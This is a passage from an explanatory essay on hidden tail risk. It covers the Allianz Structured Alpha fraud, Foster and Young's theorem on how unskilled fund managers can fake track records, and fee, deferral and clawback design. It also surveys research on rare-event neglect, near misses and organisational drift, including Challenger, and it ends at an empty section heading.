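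The managers also falsified past returns to hide how sensitive the fund was to a sudden market drop. On 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 fell about 4% and the fund lost more than 18%, which would have shown a careful investor that sensitivity. The managers reported a smaller loss for that day and reduced the gains on nearby days, which kept the total about right but made the fund look less volatile. Such changes would distort any performance score that depends on volatility, including the Sharpe ratio.

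The company told investors that it had three lines of defence: the business, its risk, compliance and legal departments, and its internal auditors. But nobody outside the team had the job of checking whether the funds held the promised hedges. In 2017 the auditors found inaccuracies in marketing material, but left the review to product specialists in the same team, whose pay depended on the funds' results. Several colleagues noticed that the managers were changing numbers. The managers said they were correcting the back office's errors, which was believable because the back office did make some.

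When markets crashed in March 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion and closed. Investors lost over $3.2 billion of their original investment. Even the true stress tests would have understated the damage. Those in the table show losses of 31% to 42%, but the funds as a group lost more than half their value. The comparison is rough, because the tests modelled a single day for individual funds and the crash lasted weeks. Still, an investor who had seen a projected loss of 42% would have known that the promised protection was inadequate.

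The U.S. Department of Justice found no evidence that anyone outside the team knew about the misconduct before March 2020. But the team brought in about a quarter of the subsidiary's revenue from 2016 to 2019, and Tournant and his co-manager Trevor Taylor each received $13 million in 2019.

The subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to securities fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged*. It paid more than $3 billion in restitution and a criminal fine of about $2.3 billion, and forfeited about $463 million, according to MLex's *Former Allianz chief investment officer pleads guilty in US to adviser fraud* (2024). Taylor and Bond-Nelson pleaded guilty first, and Tournant followed in June 2024.

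None of the three went to prison. Tournant received 18 months of home incarceration, three years of probation and a $250,000 fine, and forfeited $17.6 million. Taylor received three years of probation and forfeited $13.5 million. Bond-Nelson received probation with three months of home confinement and forfeited $1.6 million. The SEC (2025) announced final civil judgments against them, dated 26 November 2025, and all three are barred from the industry.

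### The funds that survived

Journalists and prosecutors seldom study funds that took the same risk as the failed ones and survived. Suppose one strategy loses 60% about once every five years and another loses 60% about once a century. A collection of failures would contain similar stories about both, although the first is ruinous and the second may be a good bet. The stories give a fair idea of how large the loss can be, but estimating its probability requires counting every fund that made the trade, including those that never lost.

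Some investors survived. According to Orr, the Canada Pension Plan's investment board lost C$700 million on its own volatility trades in March 2020, reported the loss openly and kept the programme going. Its risk managers sat with the traders and had to approve their positions. QVR Advisors, a hedge fund firm, had warned clients about trades like Malachite's and had spent years explaining to investors why it was earning less than its rivals. Its main volatility strategy gained 59% in the first quarter of 2020.

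Some funds also reduced their exposure in time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much tail risk stock-oriented hedge funds would have had in October 2008 if they had kept the shares they owned before the crisis. The funds' actual tail risk was significantly lower. They had sold some of their most crash-prone shares, and before the crisis they had bought puts on a wider range of companies.

Hedge fund databases tend to leave out failures, the opposite bias from case histories. Reporting is voluntary, and a fund often joins a database after a good start and adds its earlier returns. Jurek and Stafford cite Burton Malkiel and Atanu Saha, who found that returns added afterwards were 7.34 percentage points a year higher than those reported at the time, in data from 1994 to 2003. Including funds that had closed lowered the average return by another 4.42 points a year between 1996 and 2003.

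## Why pay tied to results cannot screen out hidden tail risk

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010) that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones solely on the basis of their returns. In an earlier version, the 2008 working paper *The Hedge Fund Game*, they made the weaker claim that such a scheme is extremely hard to write. A scheme that worked would let investors sort managers without inspecting their portfolios, even though managers know more about their own trades than investors do. Skilled managers would accept the contract, and unskilled ones would turn it down because they expected to lose money on it.

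### How to copy any track record

Let x be a fund's growth over a year divided by the growth of its benchmark, so that 1.10 means the fund beat the benchmark by 10%. An unskilled manager is one who can't beat the benchmark on average. Foster and Young's theorem is that such a manager can still reproduce any sequence of results x1, x2, …, xT, with none below 1, with a probability of at least

1 / (x1 × x2 × … × xT)

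The proof describes trades a manager could make. Suppose the manager has $100 million in Treasury bonds and wants to beat them by 10% this year. The manager sells cash-or-nothing puts, which pay $1 if a stock index finishes below a set level and nothing otherwise. The level is chosen so that each put costs 1 − 1/1.10, or 9.09 cents. Selling 110 million of them brings in $10 million, so the fund holds $110 million, exactly enough to cover the puts. If the index finishes below the set level, the fund pays out all $110 million and has nothing left. Otherwise, it keeps the money and has beaten the bonds by 10%.

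The chance of collapse is no higher than the price of the put. In the standard option-pricing model, the price v (ignoring interest over the option's short life) and the true probability of a payout p are

v = Φ[(ln s − rΔ + σ²Δ/2) / (σ√Δ)]

p = Φ[(ln s − μΔ + σ²Δ/2) / (σ√Δ)]

Φ is the cumulative probability under a bell curve, s is the set level divided by today's index, Δ is the time to expiry in years and σ is the index's volatility. The formulas are the same except that the first uses the riskless rate r and the second uses the index's expected growth rate μ. Since shares are expected to grow faster than Treasury bonds, p is smaller than v. With a riskless rate of 5%, expected growth of 10% and a volatility of 20%, a one-month put costing 9.09 cents has a set level about 7% below the index and pays out about 8% of the time.

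If the manager repeats the trade once a year, the probability of beating the benchmark by 10% every year for ten years is at least 1/1.10^10, or 38.6%. A similar trade works when the benchmark is risky, using options that pay out in units of the benchmark.

The second half of the theorem shows that, as long as the contract never requires the manager to pay anything, the unskilled manager's expected fees, as a share of the money the fund is expected to deliver, are at least as high as the skilled manager's. The skilled manager still earns more in dollars because their fund really grows. Under the usual contract, which charges 2% of the fund and 20% of profits above the benchmark, the unskilled manager in this example would collect about $42 million over ten years on average, and the skilled manager about 1.8 times as much.

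### Repairing the contract

Many contracts have a high-water mark, so the manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This hardly affects the unskilled manager. A fund that holds Treasury bonds and sells puts reaches a new peak every year until it collapses, so the manager earns a bonus each year until then and would earn none afterward even without the high-water mark.

Deferral looks more promising, because it gives the disaster time to happen. Suppose the manager receives the whole bonus at the end of ten years, and still takes the 2% fee every year. For a fund that starts with $100 million, the results are:

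| After ten years | Fund survives (38.6%) | Fund collapses (61.4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's bonus | $43.3 million | 0 | $16.7 million |
| Investors' money | $302 million | 0 | $116 million |
| Treasury bonds alone | $163 million | $163 million | $163 million |

*The Hedge Fund Game* gives the expected bonus as $43.3 million, but the manager receives that amount only if the fund survives. After allowing for the chance of collapse, the expected bonus is $16.7 million, or about $10 million at today's value. The argument still holds at the lower figure. Yearly fees add about $24 million on average, so the manager expects almost $41 million in total, barely less than with yearly bonuses. Waiting another year cuts the chance of survival by a factor of 1.10 but raises the fund's reported size by the same factor.

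A clawback lets investors recover bonuses they have already paid. If the fund collapses, a fully effective clawback leaves the manager where deferral would, with no bonuses from the good years. Taking back more than the manager received would be a penalty.

Another proposal is to make managers invest in their own funds. A manager who puts $10 million into Treasury bonds will have $16.3 million after ten years. In the put-selling fund, before fees, the same stake has a 38.6% chance of becoming $42.2 million and otherwise becomes worthless, so its expected value is also $16.3 million. The requirement therefore costs an unskilled manager nothing on average, although the fund is much riskier than the bonds. Managers can also offset their stake by making the opposite trade in a private account.

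### Why penalties deter the skilled too

Foster and Young considered penalties the most satisfactory repair in theory. To make a penalty enforceable, the manager must deposit the largest possible amount in escrow, where it earns only the benchmark return. Let δ be that deposit, φ the manager's bonus and X the total excess growth of the fund, with everything measured relative to the benchmark. An unskilled manager collects the bonus with probability 1/X and otherwise loses the deposit, so the contract is attractive if

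φ / X > δ × (1 − 1/X)

A skilled manager never loses the deposit but gives up the chance to invest it. Managed privately, δ would have grown to δX, so the skilled manager accepts only if

φ + δ > δX

Both conditions simplify to φ > δ × (X − 1), so any deposit large enough to keep out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones.

In the ten-year example X is 2.59, and a 20% bonus on the excess growth of a $100 million fund is worth $31.9 million. If the contract requires a $20 million deposit, the unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of winning $31.9 million and a 61.4% chance of losing $20 million, so the expected gain is zero. The skilled manager also breaks even, because the bonus only replaces the $31.9 million of private profit that the deposit would have earned. Both managers would therefore accept a smaller deposit and refuse a larger one.

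The argument relies on skilled managers earning the same returns on their own money. Some strategies need research staff or trading systems that $20 million can't support. A manager with such a strategy has no equally good use for the deposit, and would accept a penalty that an unskilled manager would refuse. Penalties may therefore work where skill is valuable only on a large scale.

*Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* takes a more favourable view of penalties. It models a manager whose option-like fee gives them a reason to ignore the risk of sudden market falls, especially in a job that lasts only a few years, and recommends a negative fee after very poor results. A negative fee could make an existing manager more careful even if it doesn't screen out unskilled managers.

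### How much the theorem assumes

The calculations assume that managers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average earnings. Most people would not accept a 61% chance of ending their career in disgrace. Foster and Young reply that a cautious manager can start several funds that appear to be separately managed, each selling puts whose risks are independent of the others. With twenty such funds, about eight would survive ten years on average, and the chance that none would is less than 1 in 10,000. However, investors might notice that the other twelve had failed, and a single crash could hit all twenty funds if the puts were related.

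The manager also needs to be able to sell enough puts at a fair price. No lender has to trust the fund, since it can cover the payout in full. Trading costs would reduce the fund's chance of survival, but not drastically. If they raised the yearly chance of collapse to 11%, the fund would still have a 31% chance of lasting ten years.

A track record carries some information. A bet with an average gain of zero has a probability of at most 1/X of multiplying money by at least X, so a very large cumulative gain is hard to fake. To bring that probability to 5% or less, a manager must beat the benchmark by a total factor of 20. That takes 32 years of beating it by 10% a year, or about 150 years at 2%. Even then, an investor who picked the best of a hundred records could easily have picked a lucky one.

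The most important assumption is that investors can't see the trades. Foster and Young concluded that skilled managers have to distinguish themselves by being more open about their strategies and risks. Otherwise, they warned, the fund business could end up like a used-car market in which buyers can't recognise a bad car, so they stop trusting any car and the sellers of good ones leave.

### Paying for skill without rewarding gambles

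Skilled managers can also have reasons to gamble. In *On the Failures of Bonus Plans*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2015) imagine an investor who promises new money to whichever of two firms earns more this year. Each firm can buy a bond that pays 5% for certain, or one that pays 5.1% with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. The second bond returns only 3.06% on average, but both firms buy it, because a firm that bought the first would lose the contest 60% of the time if its rival bought the second.

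The investor can remove this incentive by making each firm's share of the money rise or fall in a straight line with the gap between their returns. A large loss then costs a firm as much as an equally large gain would earn it. For two firms, the first one's share is

1/2 + (r1 − r2) / (4M)

where r1 and r2 are the final values of a dollar invested with each, and M is the largest value possible. In this example, a lead of five percentage points moves only about 1.2% of the new money, which is a weak reward. The investor also has to know the range of possible outcomes in advance, because the plan splits the money equally if a result falls outside it. A hidden disaster is exactly the kind of result the investor would leave out. Lagziel and Lehrer prove that the only plan guaranteed to work in every market is one that ignores results altogether.

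In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, Makarov and Plantin (2015) design a contract for a manager who can secretly choose any gamble with an average gain of zero. Of all these gambles, the best for improving a reputation in a simplified version of their model is selling disaster insurance, with random noise added so that investors can't identify the trade.

Gambling pays in this model because investors add money after good results, so profits rise faster than reputation. For example, if doubling a manager's reputation would quadruple future profits and losing it would reduce them to zero, a fair coin toss between the two doubles expected profits. The temptation is stronger for impatient managers and those whose strategies can absorb a lot of new money. It is strongest for "fallen stars", who looked promising at first and then did badly. A high-water mark prevents gambling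 if investors never add or withdraw money, but generally not if they do.

Makarov and Plantin propose deferring pay to dates that depend on the manager's cumulative performance. A gamble can mislead investors only temporarily, since true skill shows in the long run, so the contract times pay so that the manager can't profit from misleading them. The promised pay also has to keep up with what the manager could earn elsewhere, or the manager would leave or renegotiate.

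This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, who look for a contract that turns away managers with no skill at all. That is harder than Makarov and Plantin's aim, which is to stop a manager from gambling while investors are still learning about their skill. Makarov and Plantin's contract also works only if investors learn the truth while they can still withhold pay, and a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 74% chance of not happening during a 30-year career. Lagziel and Lehrer cite another exception, by He and colleagues (2015), in which managers deposit their own money to absorb losses and the fund closes once losses reach a set limit. That should work well against gradual losses, but a fund that has sold cash-or-nothing puts can drop from a record high straight to zero, before it can be closed at the limit.

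Investors could also pay for something other than returns. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) examines a contract in which an expert receives a fixed payment, names an outcome that they claim can't happen, and pays a penalty if it does. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, the payment is 1 and the penalty is 5. A charlatan who guesses will be wrong a quarter of the time and expects to lose 0.25, while an expert who can find out which outcome is impossible expects to gain 1, less the cost of the research. The contract works poorly when disasters are rare. If one outcome has a probability of 0.1%, the charlatan can name that one, and the penalty would have to be more than 1,000 times the payment to make this unprofitable.

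Removing explicit bonuses wouldn't remove the problem either. *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015) models managers who take on disaster risk to impress investors who chase returns. Some do so even when investors would later reward managers who had protected them, because protection is expensive and makes a manager look worse until the disaster comes.

### What investors have actually paid

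High-water marks have worked poorly in practice. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied nearly 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The average contract set the performance fee at 19% of profits, but investors as a group paid 49.6% of their total profits in performance fees, and 63.6% with management fees included.

About half the difference arose because investors can't set one fund's losses against another's gains. An investor who gains $100 in one fund and loses $100 in another has made nothing, but still owes a fee of about $20. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees and still collected $4.4 billion in performance fees. Most of the rest came from investors leaving, or managers closing funds, after losses. A fund below its high-water mark can't charge performance fees until it recovers, but investors lose that benefit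 when they leave or the fund closes. These figures cover all kinds of losses, so they don't measure hidden tail risk, but they show that managers usually keep fees on profits that later disappear.

A high-water mark can also encourage managers who are below it to gamble. *Bad Bets* (de Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef, 2013) found that when hedge fund managers fell below the level at which they earn performance fees, they took 50% more risk and their returns dropped by 2.3 percentage points. This fits the prediction about fallen stars.

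The evidence from mutual funds is more favourable to performance pay. *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2016) found that funds did better when they tied their managers' pay to performance, especially over a longer period. Mutual funds disclose their holdings and can borrow much less than hedge funds, so their managers have fewer ways to manufacture returns, and a bonus is more likely to reward real work. Still, how investors structure these fees may matter. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026) calculates that performance fees tilt mutual fund managers' rewards towards the short term.

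### Bank bonuses since 2008

After the financial crisis, regulators in many countries made banks defer bonuses and allow for clawbacks. They had reason to suspect that pay was part of the problem. In a 2008 report to shareholders on its mortgage losses, quoted by Makarov and Plantin, the Swiss bank UBS admitted that its pay system had not effectively distinguished profits that came from skill from those that came from cheap funding.

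Banks can respond to deferral rules by rewriting the rest of the pay contract, a weakness that Foster and Young's model leaves out. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, assume that shareholders expect the government to rescue a failing bank, and so want their managers to take more risk than is good for the public. Delaying bonuses makes pay more expensive without changing what shareholders want, so it makes the bank safer only if it adds more to the cost of encouraging carelessness than to the cost of encouraging care.

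In their model, a moderate delay reliably helps if bankers have good offers elsewhere. A very long delay always backfires, because encouraging care requires larger bonuses, which cost more to delay. Banks can also get around a clawback by converting part of the bonus into salary. The legal scholar Spindler doubts that deferred shares affect behaviour much unless the restriction is long compared with the executive's time in the job.

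Britain had some of the strictest rules on deferring bankers' bonuses until October 2025, when the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority relaxed them. The longest wait for a senior banker's full bonus fell from eight years to four, and payments can now start after one year instead of three, according to the PRA (2025). A bank must now defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, down from £600,000. The regulators wanted to make Britain more competitive and to reverse a shift from bonuses to fixed pay, which is harder to cut when something goes wrong.

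The evidence the regulators cite suggests that bankers can receive most of their deferred pay before their firms discover a bad outcome. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement behind the change, reports that firms discovered 70% of the bad outcomes from risk-taking within four years, but less than half within three. If a bank pays the deferred amount in equal yearly parts, bankers will have received three-quarters of it by the end of the third year. The figures also count only problems that someone has discovered, so they understate how long the slowest ones take to emerge. The regulators point out that banks can still claw back bonuses and must freeze payments to anyone under investigation.

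The United States has no comparable rule. In 2010 Congress ordered six agencies to write one by April 2011. Four of them revived a 2016 proposal in 2024, but one, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew from it in March 2025, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. The SEC then moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). By March 2026 the agencies had still not issued a joint rule, as the updated recommendations in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) show. (The GAO is the auditing office of Congress.)

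It's unclear how much a rule would have helped in 2023, when three large American banks failed, one of them on the same day it paid bonuses. The GAO compared the three with eight similar banks and found little difference in pay. Performance-based pay made up a median of 86% of executives' packages at the failed banks and 83% at the others, and every package included features meant to discourage risk. Nobody could have picked out the three failures from their pay contracts, though a comparison of only eleven banks can't show that pay was harmless.

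### What openness can add

Disclosing positions defeats the simplest version of Foster and Young's trade if investors look while the puts are open. The manager needs to have them open for only one day a year. A year-end report would show only Treasury bonds, and an inspector who checked on one random trading day each year would have about a 4% chance of seeing the puts in ten years. Investors would need daily records of every trade.

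Even daily records wouldn't be enough for a fund like Lo's second one, whose risk lies in its trading rule. Investors would also have to know the rule and have limits that stop the manager from departing from it. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* uses contract theory to reach a similar conclusion, that trading restrictions are essential because managers who can trade freely can undo the incentives in their fees. Caps on borrowing and on the size of each holding would stop Lo's fund from buying more and more of a collapsing share. Someone independent of the manager has to check that the fund stays within these caps and supply the records, since the managers of Structured Alpha altered the reports that would have exposed their fund.

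## How selection and experience favour hidden exposure

In Foster and Young's proof, an unskilled manager knows what risk the trades hide. But hidden tail exposure can also spread through a profession where everyone is honest and believes in their own strategy, if people with good results keep their jobs, attract money and are imitated.

### A thousand honest managers

Suppose 1,000 managers start with the same amount of money. Half earn 5% a year safely. The other half earn 7% in a normal year, but each has an independent 5% chance every year of losing everything. Their expected return is

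0.95 × 1.07 − 1 = 1.65%

a year, about a third of what the safe managers earn. After ten years, 0.95^10 or 59.9% of the risky managers are still in business, which is about 299 people. Each survivor has turned a dollar into $1.97, compared with $1.63 for a safe manager, so the survivors fill the top 299 places. An investor who hires anyone from the top quarter of the original thousand is certain to get a risky one. Averaged over all 500, including the 201 who lost everything, the risky strategy turned a dollar into only $1.18.

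Failures alone reduce the risky strategy's share of the managers still in business from 50% to 37%. Imitation can reverse this decline. Suppose newcomers replace the failed managers and copy whoever has the best record, and each year one in twenty safe managers switches to doing the same. Failures then no longer reduce the number of risky managers, because a newcomer with the same strategy replaces each one who fails. After ten years, 299 managers are safe and 701 are risky, and the expected number of failures has risen from 25 to 35 a year.

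If a single event would ruin all the risky managers, safe managers who switch to the risky strategy before it happens will not have seen any colleague go bankrupt using it.

### Learning from a few draws

People choose among their own habits similarly, by keeping what has worked. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested whether people choose differently when they learn about a risk by experience rather than by reading about it. In the experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa made a set of choices between two options, with points worth two cents each. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click produced a random outcome from that option. Clicks were free and unlimited, and when students had seen enough they chose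 one option for a real payoff.

Every student faced three of six problems. In four of the six, one option was a sure thing:

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Rare outcome | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
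| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

Students who had sampled the gamble chose it more often than the other group did when its rare outcome was bad, and less often when its rare outcome was good. They chose as if rare events mattered less than their probabilities warranted. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

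The first problem most closely resembles a hidden tail exposure. The gamble loses nothing nine times in ten, but its expected loss of 3.2 is slightly worse than the sure loss of 3. Of the 25 students who sampled it, 12 saw the large loss in fewer than one in ten of their draws, and all 12 chose the gamble. Only 6 of the other 13 did.

Many students missed the large loss because they stopped sampling early. The median student made 15 draws per problem, about seven from each option. With seven draws, the chance of missing an event is 48% if its probability is 10%, and 93% if its probability is 1%.

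### Small samples or faulty weighing

A much larger body of evidence gives a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between described and experienced risks was 9.7 points. When people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, the gap averaged about 20 points and grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It almost disappeared when both options were risky. The original 36 points therefore look high, although most of the original problems included a sure thing, which produces a larger gap.

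People may neglect a rare event because they never see it, or see it too seldom, in which case they could be reasoning well from a poor sample. Or they may see it often enough and give it too little weight. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued for the first explanation in 2006, according to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain.

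In 36% of the trials that Wulff and colleagues examined, at least one possible outcome never appeared, and they concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. But the gap remained when researchers reduced or removed sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws or by making the draws match the true probabilities. Across those experiments, it averaged 14.8 points and ranged from 3.5 to 26.1.

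Subtracting 14.8 from 20 doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much of the gap comes from sampling error, because the remedies change more than the sample. (The estimate would be about a quarter, which fits poorly with the conclusion that small samples are the main cause.) A person who has to make 100 draws can't decide when to stop, and that decision seems to affect which draws count. Later draws predicted people's final choice better than earlier ones when they chose their own stopping point, but the order made no difference when the experimenter set the number of draws.

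Wulff and colleagues also looked at ordinary trials in which the frequencies people saw happened to be within a tenth of the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. So sampling error doesn't explain the whole gap, but it isn't clear that people underweight the rare events they have seen. Among the analyses that estimated the weights directly, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight after sampling, and 14 found too much.

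This dispute matters less for rarer disasters, because more people never see one and can't weigh it at all unless they learn about it in some other way.

### One burn and no second try

Experience can also make people too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A person who gets a bad result from something tends to avoid it, and so never finds out if the result was just bad luck. A person whose first result is lucky keeps going and soon learns that the luck was unusual, so overestimates are corrected while underestimates persist. Denrell and March showed that this biases learning and competitive selection against risky and novel options.

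The bias can arise even if nobody avoids the option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the payoff follows a bell curve with a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two draws, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. Suppose the first two draws average +1. Later draws average zero, so the expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two draws average −1, the expected final average is −2/3, or −0.67, because one extra draw moves the average back toward zero less than ten would.

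Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final averages are too low overall. With k first draws, h further draws after a good start and l after a bad one, the expected final average is

−σ × √k × (h − l) / [√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoff. In the example this gives −0.141, and about 59% of learners finish with a negative average. The bias disappears in the long run as the samples grow. Even a Bayesian learner, who allows for the size of the sample, isn't immune. Averaged over all such learners the beliefs are correct, but when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, more than half of the learners end up too pessimistic.

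Denrell notes that other researchers have used field data to show that the hot stove effect can explain how much risk executives take.

### When each bias wins

These two biases push people in opposite directions, and which one is stronger depends largely on how soon the losses come. Suppose people give up a strategy at their first loss. After ten periods, 90% are still using a strategy that loses 1% of the time, compared with 35% for one that loses 10% of the time and fewer than 1% for one that loses 40% of the time. These figures don't depend on the average payoff, so most people may keep a ruinous strategy that rarely loses and abandon an excellent one whose large gains outweigh its frequent losses.

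Teodorescu and Erev (2013) compared the two situations directly in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*. Twenty students, who did not know the payoff rules, played two games of 100 turns, each with 144 unmarked keys on a screen. Pressing a key for the first time brought a gain or a loss, and pressing a familiar key always paid nothing. In the "rare disasters" game, a new key paid 1 shekel with a probability of 90% and otherwise cost 10, so exploring lost 0.1 shekels on average. In the "rare treasures" game, the gains and losses were swapped, so exploring gained 0.1 shekels on average.

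By the last 20 turns, players were trying new keys 69% of the time in the rare disasters game, where doing so was a mistake, and only 31% of the time in the rare treasures game. Lucky samples can't explain this, since new keys had cost them an average of 0.32 shekels in the first game and earned them 0.08 in the second. The usual outcome influenced them more than the average did. In a later experiment with 40 people, where the chance of a disaster was only 5%, players also tried new keys on 70% of turns, even though familiar keys paid more on average.

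Teodorescu and Erev found little sign of the hot stove effect, as people reacted about equally to rare gains and rare losses. This may be partly because the stakes were low. A student who lost 10 shekels, less than three dollars, could press another key a few seconds later, but a fund that loses everything, or a manager who loses a career, may never get another chance.

The biases can also reinforce each other in a profession. After 50 periods of the two-outcome bet, which gains 1 or loses 150, about 40% of those who took it have had the loss. If they all quit, only people who have never had the loss remain, and a newcomer who asks them about the strategy will hear only praise. Those who quit would have been right about this bet, but if the loss had been 50, they would have abandoned a good strategy because of one bad result.

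Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, or remembering less reliably, weakens the hot stove effect because people give a disappointing option more chances. But they also persist longer with options that really are bad.

### Challenger and the damage that became normal

Organisations often have better information than someone pressing unmarked keys. They employ specialists who inspect equipment and write reports, and they sometimes see warnings years before a disaster. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, argues that they disregard these warnings because of blind spots in what they know, denial of risk, and structures that stop information from reaching the right people.

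The best-known example is the American space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. But hot gas eroded a ring on the shuttle program's second flight, in November 1981, and caused similar damage on several later flights.

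In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA, the US space agency, came to accept this damage. Each time it occurred, engineers studied it, concluded that the joint had worked with a margin to spare, and recommended flying again. That conclusion became the standard for judging the next case, so damage that had once been a departure from the design became an expected result of flying. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, they mostly followed the rules, and the reviews meant to catch problems helped make the damage look routine.

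On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged this advice, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. They argued partly about the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. Including the flights without damage would have made the link between cold and damage much clearer. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rings were damaged on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four flights at lower temperatures.

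The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successful flights before the accident could not settle the disagreement. The chance of such a record was 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were right. By the rule of three, the record was compatible with a risk as high as about 12% per flight. The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and less than one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

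Feynman also criticised NASA for treating the damage as evidence of safety. On one flight a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. He replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that nobody properly understood the joint.

### Near misses that count as successes

In experiments reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and people who worked for NASA rated the manager of a space mission. All participants read about similar decisions, but the mission either succeeded, escaped failure only by luck, or failed. The lucky manager's ratings were close to the successful manager's and well above those of the manager whose mission failed. The decision was no better in the lucky case than in the failed one, so participants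 were judging it by its outcome.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on how often a piece of equipment failed. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Its members felt safer and were more likely to choose the riskier option.

Surviving a hazard can be a reason to think it somewhat less dangerous, but a few lucky escapes justify only a small change when the earlier evidence is substantial. If equipment has failed in 20 of 100 trials, for example, three more trials without a failure lower the estimated failure rate from 20% to 19.4%.

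The effect also depends on how people interpret a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, ran experiments about a house and a Caribbean cruise threatened by hurricanes, and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, if a tree falls beside a house, the owner can conclude that the house is in a safe spot or that the next tree may hit it.

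Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found some evidence of this outside the laboratory in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, a study of American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. Georgetown University's account of the study attributes complacency to organisations turning successful practices into routines and then looking less hard for improvements. Near misses can still be valuable for estimating risk if someone records them as warnings.

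### Drifting towards the boundary

An organisation can also become more dangerous without seeing any near misses. In a 1997 article, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the staff have more work than they can bear, or accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where it is. Safety campaigns push back, but they have to continue because the other pressures never stop.

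Backup systems make this movement harder to notice. Suppose a factory has a dangerous fault once a month, and three independent safeguards that each fail to stop it 1% of the time. An accident happens only if all three fail together:

| Safeguards still working | Average time between accidents | Chance of five years without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 83,000 years | 99.99% |
| Two | 830 years | 99.4% |
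| One | 8.3 years | 55% |

A manager who stops maintaining one safeguard saves money every month and will almost certainly see no accident. Another manager, who doesn't know about the first cut, may then stop maintaining a second safeguard and feel just as secure. Neither cut looks like a large gamble on its own, but together they make accidents 10,000 times as frequent. Even then, the factory will more likely than not go five years without one.

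Rasmussen saw a similar pattern in the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster. The ferry sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo and schedule had each made decisions that seemed sensible for their own part of the operation.

### Stories told after the accident

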